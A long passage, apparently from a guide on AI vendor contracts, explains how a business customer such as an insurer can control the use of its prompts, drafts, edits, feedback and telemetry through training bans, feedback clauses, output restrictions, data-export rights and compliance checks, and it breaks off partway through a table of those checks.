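In the US government's case against Google, a court ordered the company to share search data with competitors. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, largely by paying companies such as Apple to make it the default. These deals brought Google far more queries than its rivals received, and so more data to improve its results. In September 2025 the judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but ordered it to give qualified competitors a one-time copy of parts of its search index, plus some records of what people searched for and how they responded to the results. The order excludes Google's advertising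 data and requires Google to apply privacy safeguards before it shares users' records. The judge also treated AI companies as potential competitors in search, so some of the records could go to the makers of chatbots. Google has appealed.

The Digital Markets Act both restricts gatekeepers' use of data and requires them to share it. Article 6(2) bars gatekeepers from using business users' data to compete with those users. Article 6(11) requires gatekeepers that run search engines to offer rival search engines anonymized ranking, query, click and view data on fair terms.

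The two rules address different problems, so they don't conflict. Millions of people contribute search data, and few of them lose any commercial advantage when a second search engine sees it. The aim of sharing it is to weaken the company that holds it all, though the simulation by Allcott and colleagues suggests that sharing might do little to Google's market share. The insurer's corrections come from one business and record how that business makes money. If the insurer's vendor came to dominate claims software and a court ordered it to share its training data with rival vendors, the insurer might pay less for its next tool, but every insurer that used one of those rivals would gain access to its settlement practices. The insurer would have good reason to ask the court to exclude data that the vendor's customers had supplied in confidence.

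More competition among providers does not necessarily mean more secrecy for a business customer, because an order to share data may protect the customer from a dominant provider while exposing it to its own competitors.

### What providers say in reply

Providers have three main replies to all this, and each has some force.

Providers can use firewalls to separate the people and systems that handle customers' data from those that design competing products. Courts take these seriously, as the UnitedHealth case shows, and a provider that leaks its customers' plans to its own product team risks losing those customers. Amazon's experience suggests that internal rules need outside checks. Firewalls are also better at stopping a product team from reading customers' data than at stopping it from using what a model has learned from that data. A developer can forbid the team to open any customer's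 file but still give it a model trained on all of them. To prevent this, the firewall would also have to control which models the team may use.

Another reply is that providers don't train on customers' data under business plans, such as Copilot Business and Enterprise. Zed, a code editor that competes with Cursor, extends this protection to all users, including those on free plans. Its contract bars the company and its AI suppliers from training on customer data unless the customer "explicitly opts-in". Such promises deal well with the first route while they last, but they don't usually stop a provider from counting which features customers use, and that may be all it needs for the second. A new owner may keep the promise for old data and write weaker terms for new data.

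The last reply is that shared learning benefits everyone. Cursor told its users that joining SpaceX would bring them more capable models at lower cost, which is plausible given SpaceX's computing capacity. An insurer with ordinary practices should probably let the vendor learn from its corrections, because it would gain more from its rivals' corrections than they would from its own.

The best-run insurer is in the opposite position and has good reason to stay out of the shared model. A provider that gives every customer the same discount is asking its best customers to subsidize the others. If the other leading insurers also stay out, the model will learn mostly from average practice, and the provider will have to pay the leaders more than the rest or offer them private copies.

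## Writing the clauses on data, feedback and improvements

The insurer can write most of what it wants into the contract, including a private copy of the model, if its lawyers choose words that fit the records the tool creates. A good starting text is the model agreement that the Intellectual Property Owners Association, a US trade association, published in July 2026. Bridge and colleagues, who include lawyers at Caterpillar, Capital One and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, drafted it for customers, so the opening clauses go further than most vendors will agree to. Many clauses come with a fallback that a vendor might accept and a note on what the customer risks by offering it.

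### Definitions and ownership

Vendors usually divide the records into "content" and "service data". The customer owns the content, meaning what users type and what the model returns, and the vendor may use the service data more or less as it likes. The handler's edit doesn't clearly belong to either group, because the handler didn't type it to get an answer and the model didn't write it.

Bridge and colleagues open with a much wider term, Customer Data, which covers everything that the customer owns or controls and provides to the service. This includes prompts and settings, and probably the edit too, since the handler typed it into the vendor's tool. The term fits telemetry badly, because the vendor's own software creates those records. A workable compromise is a schedule that lists the five records and states what the vendor may do with each. The schedule will go out of date when the vendor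 adds a feature, such as dictated comments, so it needs a default for unlisted records.

Vendors readily concede ownership of Customer Data, so the insurer need not bargain hard for it. Morgan Lewis points out that a vendor with a broad licence may still keep using what its models learned indefinitely.

The more valuable half of the model agreement's ownership clause makes all Customer Data confidential. This typically requires the vendor to keep the data safe, limit who can access it and continue protecting it after the contract ends, none of which follows from ownership. Vendors tend to accept this with exceptions for information that is public or that they already had. They may also want the duty to expire after a few years, which is too short to protect settlement practices that the insurer expects to use for longer.

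### Permitted uses

Bridge and colleagues would let the vendor use the data to serve this customer and for little else. Vendors usually ask to use the data to "provide, maintain and improve" their services, and Venable warns that "improve" can authorize training.

The parties can keep the word "improve" if they define it. The definition could allow the vendor to read failed drafts to find faults, count how often handlers reject drafts, and test a new version on old letters before the insurer's handlers get it. It would exclude any change to the weights of a model that other customers use, including a reward model. The insurer should want the test on old letters, but the model agreement's opening ban covers "evaluating" and might prevent it. Even under a narrow definition, a vendor that reads failed drafts will learn something about how the insurer settles claims.

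Some vendors also ask to use the data in "secure internal AI applications" that supposedly don't affect other customers. Bridge and colleagues are sceptical, because internal use can still expose the data to training and complicate audits. If the insurer allows this use, they recommend extending the confidentiality duties to those applications and forbidding the vendor to put the data into any external model.

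### The training ban and "indirect" use

The model agreement bans using Customer Data to train any model other than the customer's own. It also bars the vendor from using the data "directly or indirectly" to improve anything that other customers receive.

The word "indirectly" covers what engineers remember from customers' data. For example, one of the vendor's engineers might investigate the complaint about the ceiling letter, read a few hundred edits and notice the plumber rule. If the engineer then adds a line about plumbers' reports to the standing instructions that every insurer's tool uses, every rival gets the rule, even though nobody has copied any data or trained a model. Bridge and colleagues call this "insight laundering" and admit that it is difficult to detect or prove.

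A vendor can fairly reply that its engineers can't forget what they have seen. The same investigation might reveal that the model misreads dates, and a literal ban on indirect use would require the vendor to leave that fault in every other customer's tool. If all 100 insurers signed such a clause, each would keep paying its handlers to correct mistakes the vendor already understood. Venable notes that a model that never trains on customers' data does not improve, and suggests that customers consider whether they would get better value by allowing such training. GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) raises the concern that small government contractors may be unable to improve their tools if the government keeps strict ownership of the data.

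Both sides could probably accept a test based on what the engineer fixes. The vendor may correct a fault for everyone if it can reproduce the fault with invented data, but it may not carry over the customer's rules, thresholds or wording. Under this test, the vendor could fix the misread dates for everyone but couldn't add the plumber rule, because a model isn't faulty for lacking one insurer's private policy. Some cases will still be disputed, such as whether the model's tendency to apply the gradual-damage exclusion is an error or just stricter than this insurer prefers.

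The insurer should also check the confidentiality section for a "residuals" clause. Technology contracts often include this clause, which lets the vendor's staff use whatever they remember and would undo much of the ban on indirect use.

### Anonymized and aggregated data

Vendors often ask for free use of data they have anonymized or aggregated. Bridge and colleagues first refuse this, then offer a fallback that allows "irreversibly anonymized" data to be used for general improvement. They suggest tying the anonymization to a recognized standard such as NIST SP 800-188, a US government guide to removing identities from datasets.

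A careful lawyer would fix two flaws in the fallback. First, it excludes the customer's confidential information, which the agreement elsewhere defines to include all Customer Data. Read literally, the fallback therefore excludes all the data it is meant to let the vendor use. Second, it forbids the vendor to give an advantage to any other "specific" customer. A vendor that taught the plumber rule to all 100 insurers could argue that no specific one had gained. Deleting "specific" would close that gap, but few vendors with a shared model could sign the resulting clause.

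The model agreement gives the vendor more freedom with metadata, meaning records about use rather than the letters themselves. The vendor may combine metadata across customers to improve reliability, security and performance, as long as nobody can recognize one customer's patterns. Bridge and colleagues suggest a minimum number of customers for each statistic. If the vendor had only two insurers of equal size and told them that handlers edit 18% of drafts on average, an insurer that edits 20% could work out that the other edits 16%. This is much harder with ten customers, unless one of them supplies most of the letters. Limiting any one customer's share, say to a quarter, would solve that problem.

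The agreement also needs a small change. The vendor separately promises to keep any improvement informed by the customer's "usage patterns" out of its shared models. Unless the lawyers add an exception, a vendor that used the metadata permission to tune its model could breach that promise.

### Feedback

Software contracts have long given vendors outright ownership of customers' suggestions, so that a vendor could, for example, enlarge a "Save" button at an insurer's request without owing anyone money. This did little harm when feedback meant an email to a product manager, but a feedback button in an AI tool may send the vendor a claim file, a letter and the user's judgement of both.

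Section 9.2 of the model agreement keeps part of the old arrangement by giving the vendor a permanent, free licence to use Feedback in any of its products. Feedback means suggestions, comments or "other information" about the service, but not Customer Data, prompts or improvements derived from the customer's data. The licence also excludes outputs and any confidential information within the feedback.

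Suppose the handler clicks thumbs-down, types "Don't refuse these without a plumber's report", and the tool attaches the whole conversation. Under section 9.2:

- The click is Feedback, and the vendor may use it.
- The comment is Feedback as well, but the plumber rule inside it is confidential. The vendor may learn that the handler thought the refusal was wrong, but it may not use the insurer's rule.
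- The prompt and claim file are Customer Data, so they aren't Feedback at all.
- The draft is an output. The definition of Feedback doesn't exclude outputs, but the licence does.

The vendor can count the ratings and look through them for faults, but it can't usefully train on them. That would require pairing each rating with the response it rates, and the vendor has no licence for the response.

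The edited draft is harder to classify because it involves three definitions. The handler was fixing a letter, not telling the vendor anything, so the edit isn't Feedback in the ordinary sense, though a vendor might argue that it is "other information". The words the handler added are probably Customer Data. The sentences the handler left alone are output, which the vendor may use only to serve the insurer. The vendor therefore isn't allowed to train on either part for anyone else's benefit.

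The definitions also overlap. A typed comment is information that the customer provides to the vendor, so it is Customer Data, and Feedback excludes Customer Data. A literal reader could conclude that nothing is ever Feedback. The lawyers could avoid both problems by adding one sentence: "Edits to outputs, and any content attached to a rating or comment, are Customer Data and not Feedback; the rating and comment themselves are Feedback."

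Bridge and colleagues also offer a version for vendors with more bargaining power, under which the vendor owns all Feedback and may disclose or license it without restriction. This version leaves out section 9.2's exclusion for confidential information, so the vendor could claim the plumber rule as its own because a handler typed it into a comment box. An insurer that has to accept this version should copy the exclusion into it or turn off the comment box. A compromise lets the vendor use feedback freely except in the customer's own field.

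### The five records under three clauses

The table shows whether the contract allows the vendor to use each record to train a model that other insurers use. It assumes that "improve our services" includes training. Even under the broad clause, EU data protection law would bar the vendor from training on the lodger's medical note.

| Record | "To improve our services" | Aggregated and anonymized data only | Full ban, as in the model agreement |
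|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with claim file | Yes | No | No |
| Draft | Yes | No | No |
| Edit | Yes | Only figures, such as the share of leak letters edited | No |
| Thumbs-down and comment | Yes, with any attached conversation | Only totals | No, but the vendor may read them and act on anything that isn't confidential |
| Telemetry | Yes | Yes, once combined across customers | Only combined metadata, for reliability, security and performance |

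In a year, the broad clause would give the vendor 2.64 million drafts and 528,000 corrections. A clause limited to aggregated data would give it only statistics, which would help it decide what to fix but contain no letters for a model to learn from.

The clause in the middle column depends on the word "and", which requires data to be both aggregated and anonymized. If the clause says "or", a single document, such as a letter, qualifies once the vendor has removed the names. The vendor could then train on prompts, drafts, edits and comments almost as freely as under the broad clause.

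### Improvements, and the options between a ban and a licence

The model agreement uses the term Customer-Derived Improvements for any improvement to an AI model that came from the customer's data, settings or usage. The vendor must keep these improvements out of its shared models, and the vendor assigns to the customer any that arise anyway. Vendors usually want to own every improvement to their product, whatever its source.

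The vendor has the better argument about the assignment. If a shared model learns from 100 insurers, nobody can identify which weights belong to any one of them. Bridge and colleagues concede that the assignment has little practical value in a hosted service, because the customer can't take possession of the improvement. A more realistic division gives the insurer its own settings and an exclusive licence to any version trained on its data, and leaves the rest to the vendor. The insurer then depends on the vendor's promise not to reuse that version, and is in a weaker position than an owner if the vendor goes bankrupt.

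**A separate model for one customer.** The vendor uses the insurer's corrections to train only the insurer's private copy. Even the model agreement's full ban allows this. The copy can fall behind when the vendor moves to a better base model, and the vendor then has to retrain it. The contract should therefore state who pays for retraining and how long the vendor may keep the corrections for that purpose. The arrangement also doesn't stop engineers from learning by watching the private copy at work.

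**Limits on the field of use.** The vendor may use what it learned from the insurer, but only outside insurance, for instance in a tool that drafts letters for landlords. The insurer loses little, and the vendor can reuse lessons about tone and structure. The parties may later disagree about where insurance ends. For example, a company that sells home repair plans counts as an insurer in some places but not others, and it could benefit from what the vendor learned about when to ask for a plumber's report.

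**Exclusion of competitors.** The vendor may not supply a model trained on the insurer's data to the insurer's direct competitors. This clause suits a vendor that serves many industries, but it amounts to a training ban for one that sells a single shared model to 100 insurers, because nearly all its customers are competitors. A list of named companies is easier to enforce than the phrase "direct competitor", but it omits any rival that enters the market later. The parties could also let the vendor train on corrections after two years, by which time rivals might have worked out the practices they reveal.

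The insurer lets the vendor train on its data in return for a **price cut**, whose size depends on the estimates of gain and loss discussed earlier. The clause should tie each year's discount to that year's records. Otherwise the insurer may have to repay past discounts if it withdraws permission, while the vendor keeps the model trained on the data.

The parties can combine these options. The insurer might allow shared training on corrections of tone, keep corrections about coverage in its private copy, and exclude injury claims from both.

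### Suppliers, new owners and new terms

These promises bind only the vendor, but the claim file also goes to a model developer. The model agreement requires the vendor to name the model it builds on, summarize the developer's restrictions and report material changes in its supply arrangements. These duties mainly establish that the vendor has the right to use the model. The insurer also needs the vendor to obtain the same limits on training and retention from every company that handles the insurer's data.

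Vendors prefer to publish a list of suppliers and change it when they like. A small vendor may have to work this way because it can't renegotiate a large developer's standard terms. It can still give the insurer 30 days' notice before sending data to a new supplier, and the right to leave without penalty. Those terms would have helped in June 2026, when Anthropic's newest model on Amazon's cloud came with a new condition about sharing data. The insurer still bears the cost of moving to another tool at short notice.

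For a change of control, the insurer's best opening request is a right to approve any transfer of its data to a new owner. Vendors want to assign their contracts freely, because giving every customer a veto could make the company impossible to sell. Most vendors could accept prompt notice, a right to cancel with a refund, and a promise that the old limits will still bind the new owner.

Many contracts let the vendor share data with its "affiliates". If a rival insurer's parent company buys the vendor, the rival becomes an affiliate when the sale closes, so the clause should exclude affiliates that compete with the customer. Cursor's workflow data had already helped to train Grok before SpaceX completed the purchase, so a right that begins at closing can come too late. The limits should therefore also apply to partnerships and to any sharing with a potential buyer.

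Vendors often reserve the right to change their online terms, including the acceptable-use policies they tend to incorporate into contracts by reference. Bridge and colleagues advise, in a note on these policies, that the customer see the policy before signing, and that any material change require the customer's consent or allow the customer to terminate the contract. Without this protection, the vendor can rewrite part of the contract by editing a web page. A vendor with thousands of customers will object that it can't maintain a different policy for each. It could agree to apply changes to existing customers only at renewal, unless the law or an urgent security problem requires them sooner.

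The signed contract should also prevail over any terms users accept on screen. Otherwise, if a handler clicks "I agree" to try a new feature, the vendor could argue that the insurer has accepted new terms on training.

### What public buyers require

Governments have enough bargaining power to insist on many of these terms. The US rules start from memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), from the White House Office of Management and Budget. It applies to contracts that result from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, according to the National Law Review. Agencies must prohibit vendors from using non-public government data to train publicly or commercially available AI without explicit consent. According to a summary on JD Supra, the ban covers both agencies' inputs and the system's outputs, and vendors may collect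 and keep agency data only when the contract requires it.

The words "publicly or commercially available" allow for a model that serves only the government. This arrangement is similar to the private copy that the insurer might buy, and any wider use requires consent. The memorandum does not cover common commercial products that merely have AI embedded in them.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many federal agencies use, has written a more detailed clause. PubKGroup reported that the June 2026 draft prohibited using government data for model training or commercial purposes. GSA issued the final version as a "class deviation", an immediate change to its own purchasing rules, effective 19 October 2026. A formal rulemaking will follow. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the main changes since June and mentions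 no relaxation of the training ban. M-25-22 would require the ban in any case.

The clause applies when the government buys a language model or a product that has one as a material feature. It doesn't apply to AI that a contractor uses only internally. The June draft excluded models embedded in common products such as word processors, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* (2026). The final version expressly covers document and productivity tools, so it would probably cover a federal agency's letter-drafting assistant.

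GSA also narrowed which companies in the supply chain take on the duties. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that the June draft covered developers, operators, integrators and service providers, even those with no direct contract with the government. Nvidia objected that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." In the final clause, only subcontractors that handle government data take on the duties. A developer that receives prompts through its API is therefore covered, but a company that publishes a model and never sees a prompt is not. The insurer could use the same test in its own contract.

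The clause's treatment of telemetry may be its most useful idea for private buyers. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that GSA removed "technical system-level generated information" from the definition of outputs but added the term "Government Usage Context". The term covers records that exist because the government used the model and that, individually or in combination, reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its non-public activities, priorities or methods. An insurer could adapt this definition to cover signals such as rising letter volumes and bar the vendor from using them to develop competing services, which a training ban alone wouldn't prevent.

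The final clause also prevails over conflicting terms of service and click-through agreements. Contractors must report a material violation within 72 hours, and a change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or reduces performance within seven days. Contracting officers may add the clause to existing contracts. Few private customers could obtain all these terms, but a vendor that has accepted them for a federal agency will find it harder to tell an insurer that they are unworkable.

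The EU has published voluntary model clauses for public bodies that buy AI. The March 2025 version has a full form for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the supplier may use the public body's datasets only to perform the contract. The clauses are an add-on to an ordinary purchasing contract, and the buyer still has to write the terms they don't cover, such as payment and liability.

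## Keeping and reusing one's own logs and corrections

The insurer may want to train its own model on its 528,000 yearly corrections, to save the vendor's fee or to keep its practices away from rivals. Its contract may well give it ownership of both the drafts and the edits, but it could still be bound by an output restriction, a term that forbids customers to use outputs to build competing models. Most large providers impose one, and it could cover the corrections because nearly every corrected letter still contains sentences that the provider's model wrote.

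### What the restrictions forbid

OpenAI's services agreement forbids business customers to use output to "develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI’s products and services", unless a "Permitted Exception" applies. OpenAI's older *Business terms* (2023) included a similar exception, which let customers fine-tune OpenAI's own models. It also let them build models that mainly categorize, classify or organize data, provided they kept those models in-house. The current definition may be narrower, so customers should check their contract.

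Anthropic's commercial terms, as ConductAtlas reproduces them, forbid customers to "access the Services to build a competing product or service", which includes training competing AI models. Customers also may not help anyone else do this, so the insurer can't avoid the rule by handing its logs to a consultant. The clause has an exception for what Anthropic expressly approves, but the grammar leaves it unclear whether the exception applies to everything on the list or only to reselling the service.

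*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) quotes Google's Gemini API terms of February 2025, under which customers could not use the service to "develop models that compete with the Services". It also quotes Microsoft's consumer terms of July 2024, which were stricter because users could not use data from Microsoft's AI services to create, train or improve any other AI service, whether or not it competed.

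All three business clauses depend on what counts as competing, but the quoted passages don't define it. Suppose the insurer trains a model to draft only its own letters. It can argue that it isn't competing because it doesn't offer the model to anyone else. The developer can answer that the insurer no longer buys tokens for those letters. The insurer's reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of "competing", but a cautious lawyer would want the developer to confirm it in writing.

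The clauses would probably apply like this:

| Use of the corrections | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Reading them and writing rules into a tool's instructions | Allowed |
| Testing other vendors' tools on old letters | Allowed |
| An in-house classifier that predicts which drafts need a careful check | Allowed |
| A model that drafts the insurer's own letters | Arguable, probably allowed |
| Fine-tuning a rival developer's model to draft those letters | Arguable, with more risk |
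| A drafting tool that the insurer sells to other insurers | Risky |
| A general-purpose chatbot | Forbidden |

Fine-tuning a rival's model on the drafts is riskier because that model already competes with the one that wrote them, and OpenAI's 2023 exception covered only its own models.

The insurer hasn't signed any of these contracts, but they bind the vendor. OpenAI's agreement forbids the vendor to let its users break the rule, so the vendor will usually pass the rule on to them. The vendor may also have its own output restriction, which would be harder to get around because a model that drafts claims letters replaces what the vendor sells.

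The insurer can reduce the risk by choosing what it trains on. Letters that handlers wrote before the tool arrived contain no model text, and neither do the words that handlers add to a draft. The plumber rule is in those added words. The insurer could also choose a vendor that builds on a model with a looser licence. Meta's Llama 2 licence barred users from improving other language models with its outputs, but Henderson and Lemley note that Meta lifted the ban in Llama 3.1 and asked instead that models built this way carry the Llama name.

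### The asymmetry argument and the providers' reply

Many people find these clauses unfair because the providers don't accept the same limit. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) examined the terms of 86 AI tools. The overwhelming majority gave the provider a licence to use whatever users submitted, often for almost any purpose, and similar licences to the outputs were very common. Pandit and colleagues found the same imbalance in the six consumer services they studied, which restricted what users could do with outputs while the providers used inputs and outputs at their discretion. A provider might therefore train its next model on the chapters a novelist submits through a personal account, while forbidding the novelist to train a competing model on its answers.

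*Shadow Derivatives* (McCabe, 2026) describes a one-way flow in which a vendor learns from all its customers, while each customer learns only from the vendor. A customer who leaves returns to baseline performance, but the vendor keeps what it learned. McCabe negotiated technology contracts for twenty years at Genpact, Accenture and IBM, and reports that even large customers, who can bargain over price and service levels, can rarely bargain over who controls the learning.

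The argument is weaker for business accounts than McCabe allows. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, according to ConductAtlas' summary, Anthropic may not train on the customer's content, and it assigns its interest in the outputs to the customer. Each side therefore gives up some learning from the other. The trade is still uneven, because the customer's promise covers competing products of any kind while Anthropic's covers only training, but it is much less uneven than the novelist's deal.

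Providers reply that a rival who copies a model through its outputs benefits from the developer's very expensive work. In this technique, called distillation, the rival sends the model many varied prompts, saves the answers, and trains a second model to give similar ones. The rival doesn't need the original model's weights or training data. Henderson and Lemley describe how Stanford researchers built Alpaca, a compact model with output similar to ChatGPT's, by starting from Meta's open Llama weights and querying OpenAI's system. If anyone could do this freely, developers would have less reason to pay for the next model.

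Henderson and Lemley answer that the developers trained on billions of web pages, generally without permission, and defend this in court as fair use. They argue that it would be an "uncomfortable asymmetry" if the developers could use the world's data and then control the use of their own outputs. Providers have a good response, which is that a distilled chatbot is meant to replace the original chatbot, while a chatbot rarely replaces a novel. Courts care about such differences. In Thomson Reuters v. Ross (2025), a federal judge in Delaware rejected Ross's fair use defence for training a competing legal research tool on Thomson Reuters's headnotes, and Ross appealed.

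The reply is convincing against a company that collects millions of answers on every subject, but much less so against the insurer, which paid for each draft, has its staff correct the drafts, and would end up with a model that can write little besides claims letters.

### Whether a court would enforce the restriction

Henderson and Lemley doubt that the restrictions would survive a serious legal challenge. A model's unedited outputs probably have no copyright, so a provider has to rely on the contract to enforce the restrictions.

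US courts usually accept that a contract exists when a user has clicked "I agree". They are less consistent when a page only states, near the sign-in button, that terms apply. An insurer that has signed an agreement has little basis for arguing that no contract exists.

The more promising defence is preemption, the rule that federal law overrides state law in areas that Congress has reserved. Contract claims arise under state law, so a court may refuse to enforce a contract that recreates a right Congress deliberately left out of copyright law. Courts disagree about when this happens. In ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996), the federal appeals court in Chicago held that a simple contract between two parties differs from copyright because it binds only the people who agreed to it. Many courts have followed that decision, but the appeals court in New York took the opposite view in ML Genius v. Google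 (2022). Genius, a site where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court held that its contract claim was an attempt to control copying, which copyright law already governs. Henderson and Lemley think an AI provider whose customer trains on its outputs is in almost exactly the same position as Genius.

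In X Corp. v. Bright Data (2024), a federal judge in California went further and held that the social network X could not use its terms to build a "private copyright system" over posts that belonged to its users. The ruling concerned standard terms imposed on hundreds of millions of people, and the judge said it was not about "an arm's length contract between two sophisticated parties". It would therefore help the insurer, which negotiated its contract with the help of lawyers, less than it would help the novelist. Customers who bargain more are likely to get better terms, but they will find it harder to argue that the bad ones don't count.

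The insurer could also bring an antitrust claim. A company can generally refuse to deal with a competitor, but courts are more suspicious when it agrees to deal only with people who promise not to compete. In Crowder v. LinkedIn (2024), a court let plaintiffs proceed with a claim that LinkedIn had imposed this kind of condition on access to its data channels. The insurer would still have to prove that the provider had market power.

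These arguments are American, but in the EU, an insurer that had tried to negotiate the term could invoke the Data Act's rules on unfair terms between businesses. Those rules presume a term unfair if it prevents the weaker party from using, or getting a copy of, data that party provided or generated.

Even a valid restriction binds only the people who agreed to it. If the insurer published its corrections and a stranger trained on them, the developer would have no contract claim against the stranger, though the vendor might have one against the insurer.

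When Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2025, no model developer had sued for damages or an injunction over these terms; developers had only suspended accounts. In April 2026, McCabe still described AI contracts as full of provisions that courts had not examined, and urged judges to look harder at clauses that give vendors exclusive control over learning. The rulings since 2025 on whether training is fair use don't settle whether these terms are enforceable, because a use can be lawful under copyright and still breach a contract. For now, customers should treat the restriction as enforceable in a negotiated contract and doubtful in standard terms, and expect the provider to enforce it by cutting off access, which doesn't require a court order.

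### OpenAI's dispute with Cursor

OpenAI used that remedy in August 2026, two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor. OpenAI gave two reasons for distrusting the new owner. The first was that Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken its contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter. The second was that Musk had admitted under oath earlier that year that his AI company xAI, also now part of SpaceX, had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI pointed out that those terms were similar to xAI's own.

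According to *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, that violation consisted of using OpenAI's outputs to train Grok. Cursor would have been a rich source of more such outputs, because programmers use it all day to write, debug and review code, which are the tasks Grok needed to improve at.

OpenAI gave the longest notice its contract allowed, about two and a half months, and said it would not supply Cursor with future models, including its forthcoming Astra. It objected to what Cursor's new owner might do. It did not accuse Cursor of anything, and wrote of its "enormous respect" for a team it had worked with for nearly four years. IDC also states that nobody had accused Cursor itself of misusing OpenAI's models.

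OpenAI also had a commercial reason to leave. IDC observes that the withdrawal would strengthen Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, by removing a leading alternative. Anthropic kept supplying Cursor despite the same risk of distillation. It had earlier restricted its supply to Windsurf, another coding tool, when OpenAI moved to buy it. IDC suspects that Anthropic was more lenient this time because it wanted access to SpaceX's computing capacity. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much a decision like this comes from fear of copying and how much from ordinary rivalry.

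The plan was a limited threat to Cursor, which said that OpenAI's models accounted for only about 5% of its traffic. According to IDC, programmers could still use supported models after the shutoff date through their own API keys, which would give them their own contracts with OpenAI. OpenAI then dropped the plan under the 2 December agreement that Reuters reported.

A claims vendor that relied on one developer would be in much more trouble. If the developer cut off the vendor, the insurer could lose its tool within weeks because of a dispute it had no part in. The EU has rules to help customers switch between cloud services, but as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, they don't protect customers whose provider drops them.

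### What to log from the first day

Unless someone arranges otherwise, the insurer's claims system stores the letter that was sent but not the draft. Without the draft, nobody can later work out what the handler changed. A company that starts logging after a year of use can't recover the first year's corrections from its own files.

For each letter, the insurer should save:

- the draft as the handler first saw it, and the final letter
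- the handler's instruction, with a copy of the facts the model was given or a reference to them
- the name and version of the model, the date, and the terms in force on that date
- any rating or comment, and ideally a short reason for a large edit
- what happened afterwards, such as a complaint, a dispute or a payment

The model's name matters because the insurer may later have to separate drafts by developer. If the vendor switches from OpenAI to Anthropic, a different restriction applies to drafts produced after the switch. The last item is the most useful because it shows which corrections were right, and the vendor usually can't collect it. An edit that led to a lost dispute is a bad example to train on, even if the handler was confident in it.

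Storage costs almost nothing. If each record contains 3,000 tokens of input, a 400-token draft and a 400-token final letter, it takes up about 15 kilobytes at four characters per token. A year's 2.64 million records take up about 40 gigabytes.

How hard it is to collect all this depends on whose software the handlers use. An insurer whose own software calls a model through an API can save every prompt and response. If the handlers use the vendor's tool, the vendor has to send each draft to the claims system as soon as the tool creates it, and the insurer should ask for this before signing the contract.

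The log is a second copy of people's claim files, and it records how each handler works. In the EU, the insurer needs a legal basis and a deletion date for it, and should tell the handlers whether their managers can see it. The insurer can replace handlers' names with codes and leave out injury claims without making the log much less useful.

Individuals can do a simpler version of this. A freelance translator who drafts in ChatGPT and finishes in a word processor should keep both the draft and the final text, because OpenAI never receives the final text and so can't include it in an export.

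### Getting the rest from the provider

Export tools tend to cover conversations better than corrections. ChatGPT lets personal users download their chats, and the download has included a separate file of their ratings. GitHub's usage reports for Copilot show how many suggestions a company's programmers accepted, but not how they rewrote them. The insurer should therefore ask the vendor for a sample export before signing, and check whether each edit comes with the original draft, whether each comment is attached to the letter it refers to, and whether software can read the file. An individual in the EU can also use the GDPR's right to data portability, which covers personal data they provided to the service.

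The Data Act gives EU customers a stronger right when they switch. Its switching rules cover cloud services, including software that runs in the cloud, so they probably apply to the drafting tool even though the Act's rules on connected products don't. The vendor can require at most two months' notice from the insurer. It then has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days isn't technically feasible. After that, the insurer has at least 30 days to retrieve its data before the vendor erases it. Vendors may charge only what the switch costs them until 12 January 2027, when switching charges are banned.

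The vendor must hand over the "exportable data", which the Act defines as input and output data, including metadata, that the customer's use of the service directly or indirectly generated or co-generated. The word "co-generated" fits the handler's edit well, because the edited text comes from both the model and the handler. Drafts, ratings, comments and much of the telemetry should qualify too. The definition excludes anything protected by the intellectual property rights or trade secrets of the vendor or a third party. The vendor can therefore remove its standing instructions from the prompts, but it would struggle to justify withholding the edits. The contract must list the categories of data that the customer can take, so an insurer can check before signing whether the vendor counts edits among them.

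A right to a copy of the data does not include a right to train on it. The insurer could receive all 528,000 corrections and still be bound by an output restriction that continues after the contract ends.

### Weights that stay behind

If the vendor has trained a private copy of the model for the insurer, the insurer usually can't take that copy with it. When a customer fine-tunes a closed model such as OpenAI's, the result stays on the developer's servers, because handing it over would mean handing over the underlying model. Fine-tuning sometimes produces only a small file of adjustments, but that file is useless without the exact model it adjusts. The Data Act doesn't clearly give the insurer a right to the weights, since they are neither inputs nor outputs in the ordinary sense and the developer would claim them as a trade secret.

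The insurer is better off if the vendor started from an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The insurer can then run the adjusted weights on its own machines, provided the contract lets it have them. Bridge and colleagues treat fine-tuning with a customer's data as one of the customer's own customizations, and they give portability on termination a separate clause. The insurer can use that clause to require the vendor to deliver the weights, settings and training data together.

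With a closed model, the insurer should plan to rebuild by fine-tuning the next vendor's model on its corrections and written rules, then testing the result on a set of old letters. This costs less than it sounds, and the new base model may well be better than the old one. The output restriction causes the most trouble here, because the insurer would be training one developer's model on drafts written by another developer's model. It could avoid most of the problem by training only on what its handlers wrote. A clause letting the insurer use its drafts and edits to adapt any supplier's model for its own internal work would solve the rest, but the vendor can safely offer that clause only if its own contract with the developer allows it.

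## Checking compliance and acting on a breach

A ban on training is of little use to the insurer if the vendor can break it unnoticed. Training changes nothing that a handler can see on the screen, and the vendor holds nearly all the evidence. The insurer can run five kinds of check, listed here from cheapest to most expensive:

| Check | What a positive result proves | What a negative result proves |
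|---|---|---|
| Look up settings and account types | The provider had permission to train on some records, whether or not it did | The provider had no general permission on that date, though exceptions such as rated conversations may apply |
| Record network traffic | The software sent these records to this address | The software didn't send them during this test |
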